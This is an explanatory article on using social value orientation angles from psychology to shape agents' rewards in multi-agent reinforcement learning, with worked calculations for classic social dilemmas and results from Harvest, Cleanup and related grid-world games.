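# Social value orientation as a basis for role-based rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

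## The ring of social value orientations and how it becomes a reward

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from social psychology of how much a person weighs other people's outcomes against their own. Psychologists write it as an angle. A person at 0° cares only about their own outcome, a person at 90° cares only about the other person's, and a person at a negative angle counts the other's gain as a loss. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use this angle to set each program's reward. The angle then determines whether the program's role in the group is, for example, individualistic, prosocial or competitive.

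### Agents, rewards and dilemmas

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by acting in an environment. At each step it observes the state of the environment (often only the part nearby), picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

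The standard framework for learning with several agents is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state after all the agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. For any one agent, its co-players (the other agents) are part of the environment. They are learning too, so the environment keeps changing as their policies improve, which makes the problem much harder than learning alone.

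Agents that all share one reward form a team, and agents whose rewards always sum to zero are pure rivals. Most of what follows concerns the mixed-motive games in between, where agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. Many of these are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly. An agent that learns only from its own reward will tend to find the selfish policy, because acting selfishly gives it more reward than the alternatives whenever it has a choice.

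One remedy is to change the reward. The extrinsic reward is what the game gives an agent, such as one point for an apple. An intrinsic reward is one the designer adds to give the agent a motive the game does not supply. The agent learns from the total of the two, called the shaped reward. Researchers measure how well a group has done by its collective return, which is the extrinsic reward summed over all agents and a whole episode (one play of the game from start to finish). Comparing roles by shaped reward would be meaningless, because an agent rewarded for other agents' losses can score very well while the group earns little.

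### Given payoffs and effective payoffs

The idea that a player's motives may differ from the game's payoffs comes from interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed to explain why people in economic games often depart from what game theory predicts. In their account, the rules of a game set a "given matrix" of payoffs. Each player transforms this matrix according to how much they care about the other's outcome, then acts on the resulting "effective matrix".

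*Social Propensities* (2017) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma, as a worked example. If both players cooperate, each gets 8. If both defect, each gets 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 0. The table below shows one player's rewards under these payoffs and under the paper's transformation, in which the player counts the sum of both payoffs. The last two rows extend the calculation to a player who counts only the other's payoff and to one who counts the gap between the two.

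| What the player counts | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the player defects | Both defect | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (as given) | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 | Defect |
| Own plus other's | 16 | 12 | 12 | 8 | Cooperate |
| Other's only | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 | Cooperate |
| Own minus other's | 0 | −12 | 12 | 0 | Defect |

Under the given payoffs, defecting earns a player 4 more points than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two selfish players, who each maximise their own payoff, therefore both defect and end up with 4 each. If both instead maximise the sum of their payoffs, cooperating raises that sum by 4, again whatever the other does, so they both cooperate and end up with 8 each. If each maximises their own payoff minus the other's, defecting is better by 12 points instead of 4.

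That is convenient for machine learning, because a designer can transform the reward without changing the learning algorithm. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) explicitly compares the extrinsic reward to the given matrix, and the combined reward from which the agents learn to the effective matrix.

### From four motives to a ring

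A player may care about the sum of both players' payoffs, the difference between them, or the other player's payoff, and these can be treated as separate motives. Griesinger and Livingston (1973), in *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games*, replaced them with a single parameter, the relative weight a person puts on their own and the other player's outcomes. Each of the older motives corresponds to a particular value of this parameter.

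Their model applies to decomposed games, in which one person chooses between two splits of money or points and the other person has no move. The choice therefore reflects the chooser's preferences and not their expectations about the other person. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, someone who defects may be greedy or may simply expect the other side to defect.

The geometry is simple. Put a person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, so that every split is a point (own, other). An orientation is a direction in this plane, at an angle θ from the horizontal, and the value of a split is how far it lies along that direction:

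value = cos θ × own outcome + sin θ × other's outcome

If the available splits all lie on a circle around the origin, a person with orientation θ values the split at angle θ most, so their favourite point on the circle directly shows their orientation. A circle also treats all orientations alike. *Social Propensities* points out that it implies the same maximum length in every direction, unlike an ordinary two-dimensional space.

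Any angle is possible, but names exist for the ones at 45° steps. *Role Play* (2024), a paper on training agents for mixed-motive games, sorts its roles into these eight categories:

| Orientation | Angle | Weight on own outcome | Weight on others' outcome | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | Raise its own outcome |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | Raise both |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | Raise the others' outcome |
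| Martyr | 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | Raise the others' outcome and lower its own |
| Masochistic | −180° | −1 | 0 | Lower its own outcome |
| Sadomasochistic | −135° | −0.71 | −0.71 | Lower both |
| Sadistic | −90° | 0 | −1 | Lower the others' outcome |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | Get as far ahead of the others as possible |

Orientations on opposite sides of the ring have exactly opposite aims. The martyr, for example, is opposite the competitor and tries to fall as far behind the others as it can. The martyr is easy to confuse with the altruist, and the sadist with the competitor. An altruist will give up its own outcome to help others but doesn't value the loss itself, whereas a martyr does. A competitor values its own gains, but a sadist is indifferent to its own and would give up any amount to make the others lose a single point.

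### Measuring the angle in people

The ring measure turns this geometry into a questionnaire. Liebrand introduced it in *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour* (1984), and Liebrand and McClintock published a computerised version in 1988. A person makes 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points on the circle. In a sample item from UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, one option is $14.50 for oneself and a loss of $3.90 for the other person, and the other is $13.00 for oneself and a loss of $7.00 for the other person. The second option is worse for both people, but a competitor prefers it because it puts them $20.00 ahead instead of $18.40. Adding the 24 chosen points as arrows gives a single arrow whose angle is the person's orientation and whose length indicates how consistently they chose.

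Experimenters can also move the circle so that nobody loses money. *Social preferences correlate with cortical thickness of the orbito-frontal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, uses a circle of radius €15 centred on €15 for each person, so the lowest possible payoff is zero.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, wanted something shorter and more reliable. Their slider measure has six main items, and in each the person marks a point on a line of possible splits. One line runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. The six lines connect four splits that stand for the common orientations: (50, 100) for the altruist, (85, 85) for the prosocial person, (100, 50) for the individualist and (85, 15) for the competitor. The score comes from the average amounts the person allotted:

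SVO angle = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

Subtracting 50 from each average moves the origin to the centre of the circle on which the splits lie. Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible averages 70 for themselves and 86.7 for the other, so the angle is arctan(36.7 / 20), or 61.39°.

By the same method, a perfect competitor scores −16.26°. A perfect individualist can score anywhere from −7.82° to 7.82°, because on one item their own payoff is the same along the whole line. For a similar reason, a person who maximises the joint total scores between 37.09° and 52.91°. Murphy and colleagues set the category boundaries halfway between these ideal scores. Altruists score above 57.15°, prosocial people between 22.45° and 57.15°, individualists between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitors below −12.04°.

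These scores can't be used directly as angles on the ring, because the slider's six lines cover only part of the plane and compress the scores towards its upper right. A perfect altruist, at 90° on the ring, scores 61.39° on the slider. Putting that score into the formula for value would produce an agent that still gives its own outcome a weight of 0.48.

When people repeated the slider measure, their two scores correlated at 0.915, compared with 0.599 for the ring measure. This comparison somewhat favors the slider, because its two sessions were one week apart and the ring measure's were two weeks apart. The slider has a clearer advantage in consistency, since 98% of the participants gave a coherent order of preferences on it, while only 55% of the same people did on the ring measure.

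The study had 56 participants at a European university. Across its sessions and instruments, about 59% came out as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and 3 to 4% as competitive. Few people fall elsewhere on the ring. *Wherefore art thou competitors* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions, reports from the wider literature that altruism hardly ever appears in such games between strangers and that aggression is also rare.

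The share of competitors depends heavily on the test. In Liu and colleagues' data, it was 2.7% with the slider and 13.7% with the triple dominance measure, a set of nine three-way choices. Part of the reason is that several slider items have no distinctly competitive option, so competitors and individualists mark the same point. The slider also cannot return a score below −16.26° or above 61.39°, so it could not identify a sadist or a martyr, whereas the ring measure could. Still, nothing here suggests that many people fall on the left half of the ring, and the masochistic, sadomasochistic and martyr orientations are included mostly to complete the circle.

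The angle modestly predicts what people do. Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people take the slider and then play a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma for money. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, which leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

Researchers now also assign such angles to artificial agents, for example by describing an orientation in words. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, put real people's slider answers into the prompts of eight language models and had the models play the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass a growing pot or end the game and take the larger share. More prosocial profiles generally made the models less likely to end the game. However, when the models filled in the slider with no profile in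 the prompt, their answers shifted with the order of the options, which is evidence against their having a stable orientation of their own. In reinforcement learning, the orientation goes into the reward itself, so it does not depend on how a model interprets a description.

### The weighted-sum form

The most direct way to do this is to take the formula for the value of a split and put rewards in place of outcomes. For an agent with angle θ,

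shaped reward = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × average reward of the others

This is the weighted-sum form. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 3 while its co-players receive 1 on average. The table gives the shaped reward for the five roles that matter most in practice, both in this case and when everyone receives 2.

| Role | Angle | Own 3, others 1 | Own 2, others 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | 0° | 3 | 2 |
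| Prosocial | 45° | 0.707 × 3 + 0.707 × 1 = 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 1 | 2 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.707 × 3 − 0.707 × 1 = 1.41 | 0 |
| Sadistic | −90° | −1 | −2 |

Only comparisons along a row are meaningful, because an agent's learning depends on which of two events gives it the higher reward. The individualist gets 3 and the competitor 1.41 for the same event, but that does not make the individualist better off. The individualist, the competitor and the sadist all get a higher reward from the unequal split, while the altruist gets a higher reward from the equal one.

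A prosocial agent, at 45°, is indifferent to how rewards are divided because the formula only adds them up. Many prosocial people do care about the division. Murphy and colleagues designed nine extra slider items to separate people who want the largest total from people who want equal shares. Of 79 consistently prosocial participants, 54% were closer to wanting equality and 45% to wanting the largest total. The weighted sum is therefore a poor description of about half of the people psychologists call prosocial. An earlier design, the target-angle penalty, does respond to the division, because it subtracts a penalty whenever the observed division of reward differs from the one set by the agent's angle.

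Because the formula averages the co-players' rewards, an apple that goes to one co-player in a group of five raises that average by only a quarter of a point. A prosocial agent therefore gets 0.71 for an apple it eats itself and 0.18 for an apple that a particular co-player eats. It gives itself the same weight as the rest of the group as a whole, so each co-player counts for a quarter as much as the agent does. The psychologists' tests all involve two players, in which case this difference disappears.

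Some authors write the same preference as an exchange rate. In *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, the value of a split is a person's own points plus tan θ times the other person's points, which is the weighted sum divided by cos θ. One point for the other person is therefore worth tan θ points of one's own, which is 1 at 45° and about 0.41 at 22.5°. The tangent is infinite at 90°, and beyond that this form cannot express a negative weight on oneself. A designer who wants altruistic agents needs the sine and cosine form, which works all the way round the ring.

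The weighted sum is also linear, so apart from discounting, the timing of rewards does not affect their weight. If an agent cleans up now and its co-players eat the resulting apples a hundred steps later, those apples still enter its return with the weight sin θ. The agent still has to learn that cleaning leads to apples, whatever its angle. The angle does not always fully determine what an agent is rewarded for, since a designer may blend in a further share of the agent's plain own reward, called the mixing weight.

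### Harvest and Cleanup

Researchers usually test whether such rewards change behaviour in two games, both small grid worlds where an agent earns one point for every apple it collects. In McKee and colleagues' version, five agents play for 1,000 steps, and each sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. Every agent can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the shooter, so a group could in principle punish freeloaders.

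In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, and they grow back faster when more unpicked apples are nearby. McKee and colleagues use a variant, HarvestPatch, in which the apples grow in separate patches. A patch can recover as long as one apple is left in it, but once an agent takes the last one, the patch stays bare for the rest of the episode, even if other patches still have apples. An agent next to a patch's last apple can take it and get one point immediately and with certainty. If the agent leaves it, the benefit comes later, only if all the other agents leave it too, and may well go to another agent.

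In Cleanup, the apples grow in an orchard, and their growth depends on a river. Pollution builds up in the river at a steady rate, which slows the apples' growth and stops it past a certain level. Agents have an extra action that removes a little pollution, but its range is short, so an agent has to leave the orchard to use it. The agent collects no apples while cleaning, and the agents that stayed in the orchard collect the ones its cleaning allows to grow.

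Harvest and Cleanup are both social dilemmas, but they require different kinds of cooperation. In Harvest, nearly every agent has to hold back from picking apples, because a single greedy agent can finish off a patch. In Cleanup, a few agents can clean the river on behalf of the whole group. A group may therefore reach a high collective return in Cleanup while the agents at the river get almost no apples, and this inequality can't be seen from the collective return alone.

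## How much weight on others makes cooperation pay

In a one-shot game with two actions, an agent's better action stays the same until its angle crosses a threshold set by the payoffs. The table gives one player's payoffs in three standard two-player games. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) used these payoffs to train agents with different angles in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*.

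| Game | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The games are symmetric, so when only the player defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The calculations below apply the weighted-sum form to these payoffs for angles between −90° and 90°, where the cosine is positive.

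### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the co-player cooperates. If the agent cooperates too, both get 3. If it defects, it gets 5 and the co-player gets 0. Cooperating gives the higher shaped reward when

3 cos θ + 3 sin θ > 5 cos θ, so tan θ > 2/3 and θ > 33.7°

Now suppose the co-player defects. Cooperating gives the agent 0 and the co-player 5, while defecting gives each of them 1. Cooperating is better when

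5 sin θ > cos θ + sin θ, so tan θ > 1/4 and θ > 14.0°

An agent values one point for the other agent as much as tan θ points of its own. Each inequality therefore compares tan θ with the number of points the agent gives up for each point the other gains. If the other agent cooperates, the agent gives up 2 points by cooperating and the other gains 3. If the other agent defects, the agent gives up only 1 point and the other gains 4, so a lower angle is enough.

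Defection is dominant below 14.0°, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does, and cooperation is dominant above 33.7°. Between these angles, the agent's best choice is the opposite of its co-player's, as in Chicken. At 22.5°, for example, the agent's values (after dividing by cos θ) are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 4.24 for mutual cooperation, 2.07 for cooperating with a defector and 1.41 for mutual defection.

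Two agents at 22.5° have two stable outcomes, and in both, one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. These are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. In a third equilibrium, both agents randomise, each cooperating 46% of the time. That probability rises from 0 at 14.0° to 1 at 33.7°. Moderate concern for others may therefore produce exploitation or erratic cooperation before it produces reliable cooperation.

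Whether cooperation is dominant depends only on the agent's own angle, so an agent at 45° cooperates even with an individualist, who defects and gets 5 points while the agent gets none.

Some Prisoner's Dilemmas lack this intermediate band. With the payoffs 8, 0, 12 and 4, the earlier example from *Social Propensities*, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 4 and raises the other's by 8, so there is a single threshold at 26.6°. With 3, 0, 4 and 2, a player who cooperates gives up less and helps the other more when the other also cooperates, and the game has the structure of a Stag Hunt between 18.4° and 45°.

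### Chicken and Stag Hunt

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Swerving is cooperation, going straight is defection, and the worst outcome is that both go straight. Against a defector, cooperating is better when 2 cos θ + 5 sin θ > 0, which holds above −21.8°. Even a purely selfish agent swerves if it knows that the other won't. Against a cooperator the condition is

3 cos θ + 3 sin θ > 5 cos θ + 2 sin θ, so tan θ > 2 and θ > 63.4°

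This threshold is high because an agent that goes straight against one that swerves gains 2 points while the other loses only 1, raising the total from 6 to 7. An agent at 45°, which maximises the total in a two-player game, should therefore go straight when the other swerves. Two agents above 63.4° both swerve and get a total of 6, less than if one of them had been more selfish.

In Stag Hunt, a player who cooperates goes after a stag, which takes two hunters, and a player who defects settles for a safe payoff of 2. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 4 cos θ + 4 sin θ > 2 cos θ, which holds above −26.6°. Against a defector, the condition is

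2 sin θ > 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ, so 0 > cos θ

No angle below 90° makes hunting alone worthwhile, because the agent loses 2 points and the other player gains nothing. At exactly 90°, the agent is indifferent.

A higher angle still helps in Stag Hunt because an agent needs less confidence that its co-player will cooperate. Cooperating is the better choice when the probability that the other cooperates exceeds 1 / (2 + 2 tan θ). This threshold is 50% for an individualist, 25% at 45° and about 11% at 75°.

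| Game | Cooperating with a cooperator is better | Cooperating with a defector is better | Cooperation is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | above 33.7° | above 14.0° | above 33.7° |
| Chicken | above 63.4° | above −21.8° | above 63.4° |
| Stag Hunt | above −26.6° | at no angle below 90° | at no angle below 90° |

A prosocial agent at 45° is certain to cooperate in only one of the three games, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The thresholds are sharp because each player has just two actions. When players choose a quantity instead, the outcome can change gradually with the angle. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies the same cosine and sine weights to players' costs and studies how the equilibrium shifts in games with quadratic cost functions.

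### Dominance or equilibrium

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use a weaker standard than dominance. They add a multiple α of the total payoff to each player's own payoff and look for the smallest α at which some Nash equilibrium achieves the highest possible total. If a player would gain by leaving the best outcome, the α needed to prevent this is the player's gain divided by the resulting loss in the total.

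In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting from mutual cooperation gains a player 2 and lowers the total payoff by 1, so α is 2. The player then weights its own payoff by 3 and the other's by 2, so tan θ = 2/3 and θ is 33.7°, as before. In this Chicken and this Stag Hunt, α is 0 because selfish players already have no reason to leave the outcome with the highest total. In Chicken, that outcome is one player swerving and the other going straight, and in Stag Hunt it is both players hunting the stag.

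Players may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. In Chicken they have to settle who swerves, and in Stag Hunt each has to trust the other. A designer who can't control an agent's co-players therefore has good reason to prefer a weight on others that makes cooperation a dominant strategy.

The thresholds also depend on adding up the players' points. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) object that maximising a sum can leave some players with very little. They add up the logarithms of the payoffs instead, so that a point counts for more when its recipient has few. They require only that mutual cooperation be an equilibrium, which it is when the weight on the other player is at least log(T/R) / log(R/S), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone.

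Zero has no logarithm, so the payoffs in the formula must be positive. Adding 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a required weight of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55. With plain sums, the required weight is 0.67 in both cases. The logarithmic version responds to inequality, but its required weight depends on where the designer sets zero on the payoff scale.

### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

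Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, start from a contract instead of a motive. Each of n players agrees to keep a share s of its reward and to split the rest equally among the others. They call this reward exchange. A player's reward after the transfers is

s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

Apart from a scale factor that has no effect on choices, this is the weighted-sum form, with

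tan θ = (1 − s) / s

Keeping everything corresponds to 0°, keeping half to 45°, and giving everything away to 90°. No contract of this kind produces a negative angle. Unlike an intrinsic reward, which exists only inside the agent's training, reward exchange moves actual payoffs between players and leaves their sum unchanged. It therefore also suits self-interested agents with different owners, provided they value the reward equally and can make binding agreements.

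The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that players can keep while the exchange still resolves the dilemma by making cooperation dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, (1 − s) / s must be at least 2/3, so s* = 0.6. At that share, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 from cooperating and 0.6 × 5 = 3 from defecting. If players kept a larger share, that player would get more from defecting.

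In their own examples, Willis and colleagues find levels of 3/4 for a Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 for both a Chicken and a Stag Hunt, equivalent to 18.4° and 26.6°. These angles are far lower than those in the table above because the payoffs differ, so games with the same name can need very different angles. Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which cooperating always raises the total payoff. The Chicken in the table breaks this condition when the other player cooperates, and the Stag Hunt breaks it when the other player defects.

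A solution always exists under this definition. If every player keeps s = 1/n of its own reward, each receives an equal share of the total, and cooperating is dominant because it always raises the total. The self-interest level is therefore never below 1/n.

Sharing reward equally among co-players can make a player give away more than cooperation requires. In one three-player game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives 3 points to the next player in a circle. With equal sharing, each player can keep at most 3/5 of its reward if cooperation is to remain worthwhile, because half of what it gives away goes to a player whose choice doesn't affect it. If it shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep 3/4. A single angle can't express this targeted sharing, because the weighted-sum form averages over all co-players.

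Nor will every player want to sign. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to swerve anyway would lose by agreeing to share.

### Total welfare and the number of players

People often describe 45° as the angle at which an agent maximises total welfare. This is true only for two players. The total is the agent's own reward plus n − 1 times the average reward of the others, so the weighted sum is proportional to the total only when

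tan θ = n − 1

This result comes from arithmetic on the formula, not from an experiment. Substituting s = 1/n into the conversion between shares and angles gives the same result.

| Number of players | Angle that maximises total reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45° |
| 3 | 63.4° |
| 5 | 76.0° |
| 7 | 80.5° |

In a group of five, an agent at 45° gives each co-player a quarter of the weight it gives itself, whereas an agent that maximised the total reward would weight everyone equally. The same angle therefore puts less weight on each co-player in a larger group. Madhushani and colleagues gave some agents angles of 60° and 75° in both two-player games and a five-player game. These agents put more weight on the co-player than on themselves in the two-player games, but less weight on each co-player than on themselves in the five-player game.

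A larger group needs a higher angle if the benefit of cooperating is divided among the co-players, but not if each of them receives all of it. If cooperating costs 1 point and 3 points are divided among the others, the average benefit shrinks as the group grows. Going from two players to seven lowers the self-interest level from 3/4 to 1/3 and raises the required angle from 18.4° to 63.4°. In the version that Apt and Schäfer analyse, every co-player receives the full benefit, so the average benefit and the required angle are the same for any group size.

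### Estimating the level in longer games

Games like Harvest and Cleanup have too many policies to list and compare by payoff, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They used Harvest and Cleanup with seven agents each and Externality Mushrooms with five, all from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games.

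The researchers first trained the agents to be selfish. Training began with one agent and added more up to the full number, with each agent learning only from its own reward. In Harvest, groups of two to four preserved the apple patches in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven stripped them bare. The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. They reasoned that if selfish agents become cooperative at some value of s, selfish behaviour is probably no longer stable at that value.

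The estimate is the largest s whose collective return is not statistically worse than the best return at any s. The table shows average returns near the threshold, with the shares converted to angles.

| Share kept (s) | Angle | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 63.4° | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 67.4° | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 71.6° | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 74.5° | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. A Harvest agent therefore has to value an apple eaten by a co-player at between a third and two fifths of an apple of its own, and a Cleanup agent at between two fifths and a half. In one recording from Cleanup after this training, an agent cleaned the river full-time and ate no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others collected.

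The Harvest threshold is clear because the return nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29. The Cleanup threshold is less clear because the p-value at 0.29 was 0.06, and the researchers counted any result with a p-value below 0.1 as worse. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, Cleanup would have had the same estimate as Harvest.

The level also applies only to agents that start out selfish. For agents that had only ever played alone and then went straight into the full group, a share slightly above the estimated range was enough for cooperation, though they learned more slowly. A designer training agents from scratch may therefore be able to use a somewhat lower angle, at the risk that some groups settle into selfish behaviour.

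In Externality Mushrooms, agents can eat mushrooms that reward only themselves or ones that also reward others. The game turned out not to be a social dilemma by the paper's definition. Eating the shared kind makes more of them grow, which benefits even a selfish agent in the long run, and the collective return was highest when one of the five agents defected. Reward exchange slightly lowered the collective return.

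Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of such games, trained agents at five fixed levels of exchange. They describe each level by the weight on one co-player's reward relative to the agent's own, where 0 is selfish and 1 means that everyone maximises the total. These are the average returns in four of their nine games:

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
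| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In the two-player game Coins, a player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. To a player who puts weight w on the other's reward, such a coin is worth 1 − 2w, which reaches zero at w = 0.5, or a social value orientation angle of 26.6°. The measured return levels off at the same angle.

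The two studies disagree about Harvest. A weight of 0.4 was enough for Willis and colleagues' agents, while a weight of 1 was needed on the open map according to Guo and colleagues, who chose the smallest weight that reached 95% of the best return. A weight of 0.75 narrowly missed that threshold, and 0.5 fell well short. The studies used different maps and training methods. One group lowered its agents' self-interest gradually and the other held it fixed, so the estimated weight partly reflects how the agents learned.

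In Cleanup, the best weight was 0.5 in both studies, which is an angle of about 71.6° for seven agents. Rewarding agents for total welfare instead cut the return in *SocialJax* by almost half. Both groups of researchers suspect that when an agent's reward depends mostly on what six others do, the agent has trouble learning which of its own actions helped and can earn a high reward while doing nothing. Raising the angle from the threshold to total welfare does no harm in a one-shot game, but it can lower the return when agents have to learn from their rewards.

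## Rewarding agents for reaching a target split of reward

The weighted-sum form is the simplest way to turn an SVO angle into a reward, but an earlier method treated the angle as a target for how a group should divide its reward. McKee and colleagues introduced this method in 2020, when they brought the ring into multi-agent reinforcement learning.

They call the actual division the reward angle:

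reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The reward angle is 0° for an agent that gets everything, 45° for one that gets as much as its co-players do on average, and 90° for one that gets nothing while they get something. The shaped reward is

shaped reward = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

The weight w sets how much the target matters compared with apples. The subtracted term is the target-angle penalty.

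### One step of the game

Suppose five agents play, w is 0.2 and angles are in radians, so 90° is 1.571. If an altruist eats an apple and nobody else does, its reward angle is 0°. That is 90° from its target, the largest gap possible without negative rewards, so its shaped reward is 1 − 0.2 × 1.571 = 0.69. If only its co-players eat, its angle matches its target and there is no penalty, but its shaped reward is 0 because its own reward is 0. The table gives the same calculation for three roles.

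| Who eats an apple | Reward angle | Individualist (0°) | Prosocial (45°) | Altruist (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 0° | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| The agent and one co-player | 14.0° | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All five | 45° | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Only one co-player | 90° | −0.31 | −0.16 | 0 |
| All four co-players | 90° | −0.31 | −0.16 | 0 |

So on a single step, even an altruist gets more reward by eating an apple. It would be indifferent only if w were 0.64. In the weighted-sum form, it would get 0 for its own apple and 0.25 for a co-player's.

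The individualist's column is also unexpected. In the weighted-sum form, an agent at 0° is indifferent to its co-players, but here it loses 0.31 when they eat and it doesn't, because its target is to have all the reward. This makes it behave a little like a competitor, so a designer who wants a purely selfish agent has to set w to 0.

### Smoothing rewards over time

These figures treat each step separately, but two agents seldom eat at exactly the same moment. Two agents that take turns eating would appear to swing between 0° and 90°, although they share equally. McKee and colleagues therefore calculate the reward angle from smoothed rewards, a method that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. At each step, an agent's smoothed reward shrinks by a fixed factor and its new reward is added on top:

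smoothed reward now = decay × smoothed reward before + reward now

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a decay of 0.975, so the weight given to an apple halves in about 27 steps. Only the penalty uses smoothed rewards, and the agent still receives one full point when it eats.

Smoothing can reverse the altruist's preference, because a weight that looks too small on a single step can produce penalties over an episode that outweigh the reward for an apple. Suppose each co-player eats one apple every 40 steps, which keeps their average smoothed reward at about 1, and the altruist has eaten nothing. If the altruist eats one apple, its reward angle drops from 90° to 45° and takes many steps to climb back, and it incurs a penalty at each of those steps. With a decay of 0.975 and w = 0.2, the penalties total about 7.3 points before discounting,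 while the apple is worth 1.

Smoothing also keeps the penalty constant after all the agents stop eating, because their smoothed rewards shrink by the same factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. If five prosocial agents strip every patch in HarvestPatch and share the apples equally, none of them receives a penalty for the rest of the episode.

### What the reward angle leaves out

The reward angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, not their size. A prosocial agent is on target whether everyone gets one apple or a hundred. Its own apples still count in the first part of the formula, but it gains nothing from raising its co-players' rewards above its own. At 45°, the target-angle penalty therefore expresses a preference for equality, unlike the weighted sum.

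In Cleanup, a target of equal reward can discourage cleaning. The agents are already equal when nobody cleans and nobody eats. A prosocial agent that goes to the river moves away from its target, because the others can eat while it gets nothing. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained agents with the same formula and measured a return in Cleanup of 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°. In Coins, 45° was nearly as good as 90°, with returns of 160 and 162. Taking a coin of the other player's colour immediately makes the two players unequal, so a preference for equality is enough to prevent it.

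*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) points out a different problem. An agent that gains while the others lose can have the same negative reward angle as one that loses while the others gain. If the gains and losses are equal in size, both angles are −45°, although the first agent may be exploiting the others and the second may be sacrificing itself for them.

The formula also gives two negative rewards the same angle as two positive rewards of the same size. An agent that hits a co-player with its beam loses 1 point, while its four co-players lose an average of 12.5. Its reward angle on that step is 85.4°, the same as if it had gained 1 point and they had gained an average of 12.5. An altruist that shoots a co-player is therefore close to its target angle, and its penalty is only 0.02. In the weighted-sum form, the same shot would reduce its reward by 12.5 points.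 The problem arises because the published formula uses the ordinary arctangent, which only gives angles in the right half of the ring. A version that takes the sign of each reward separately would fix this.

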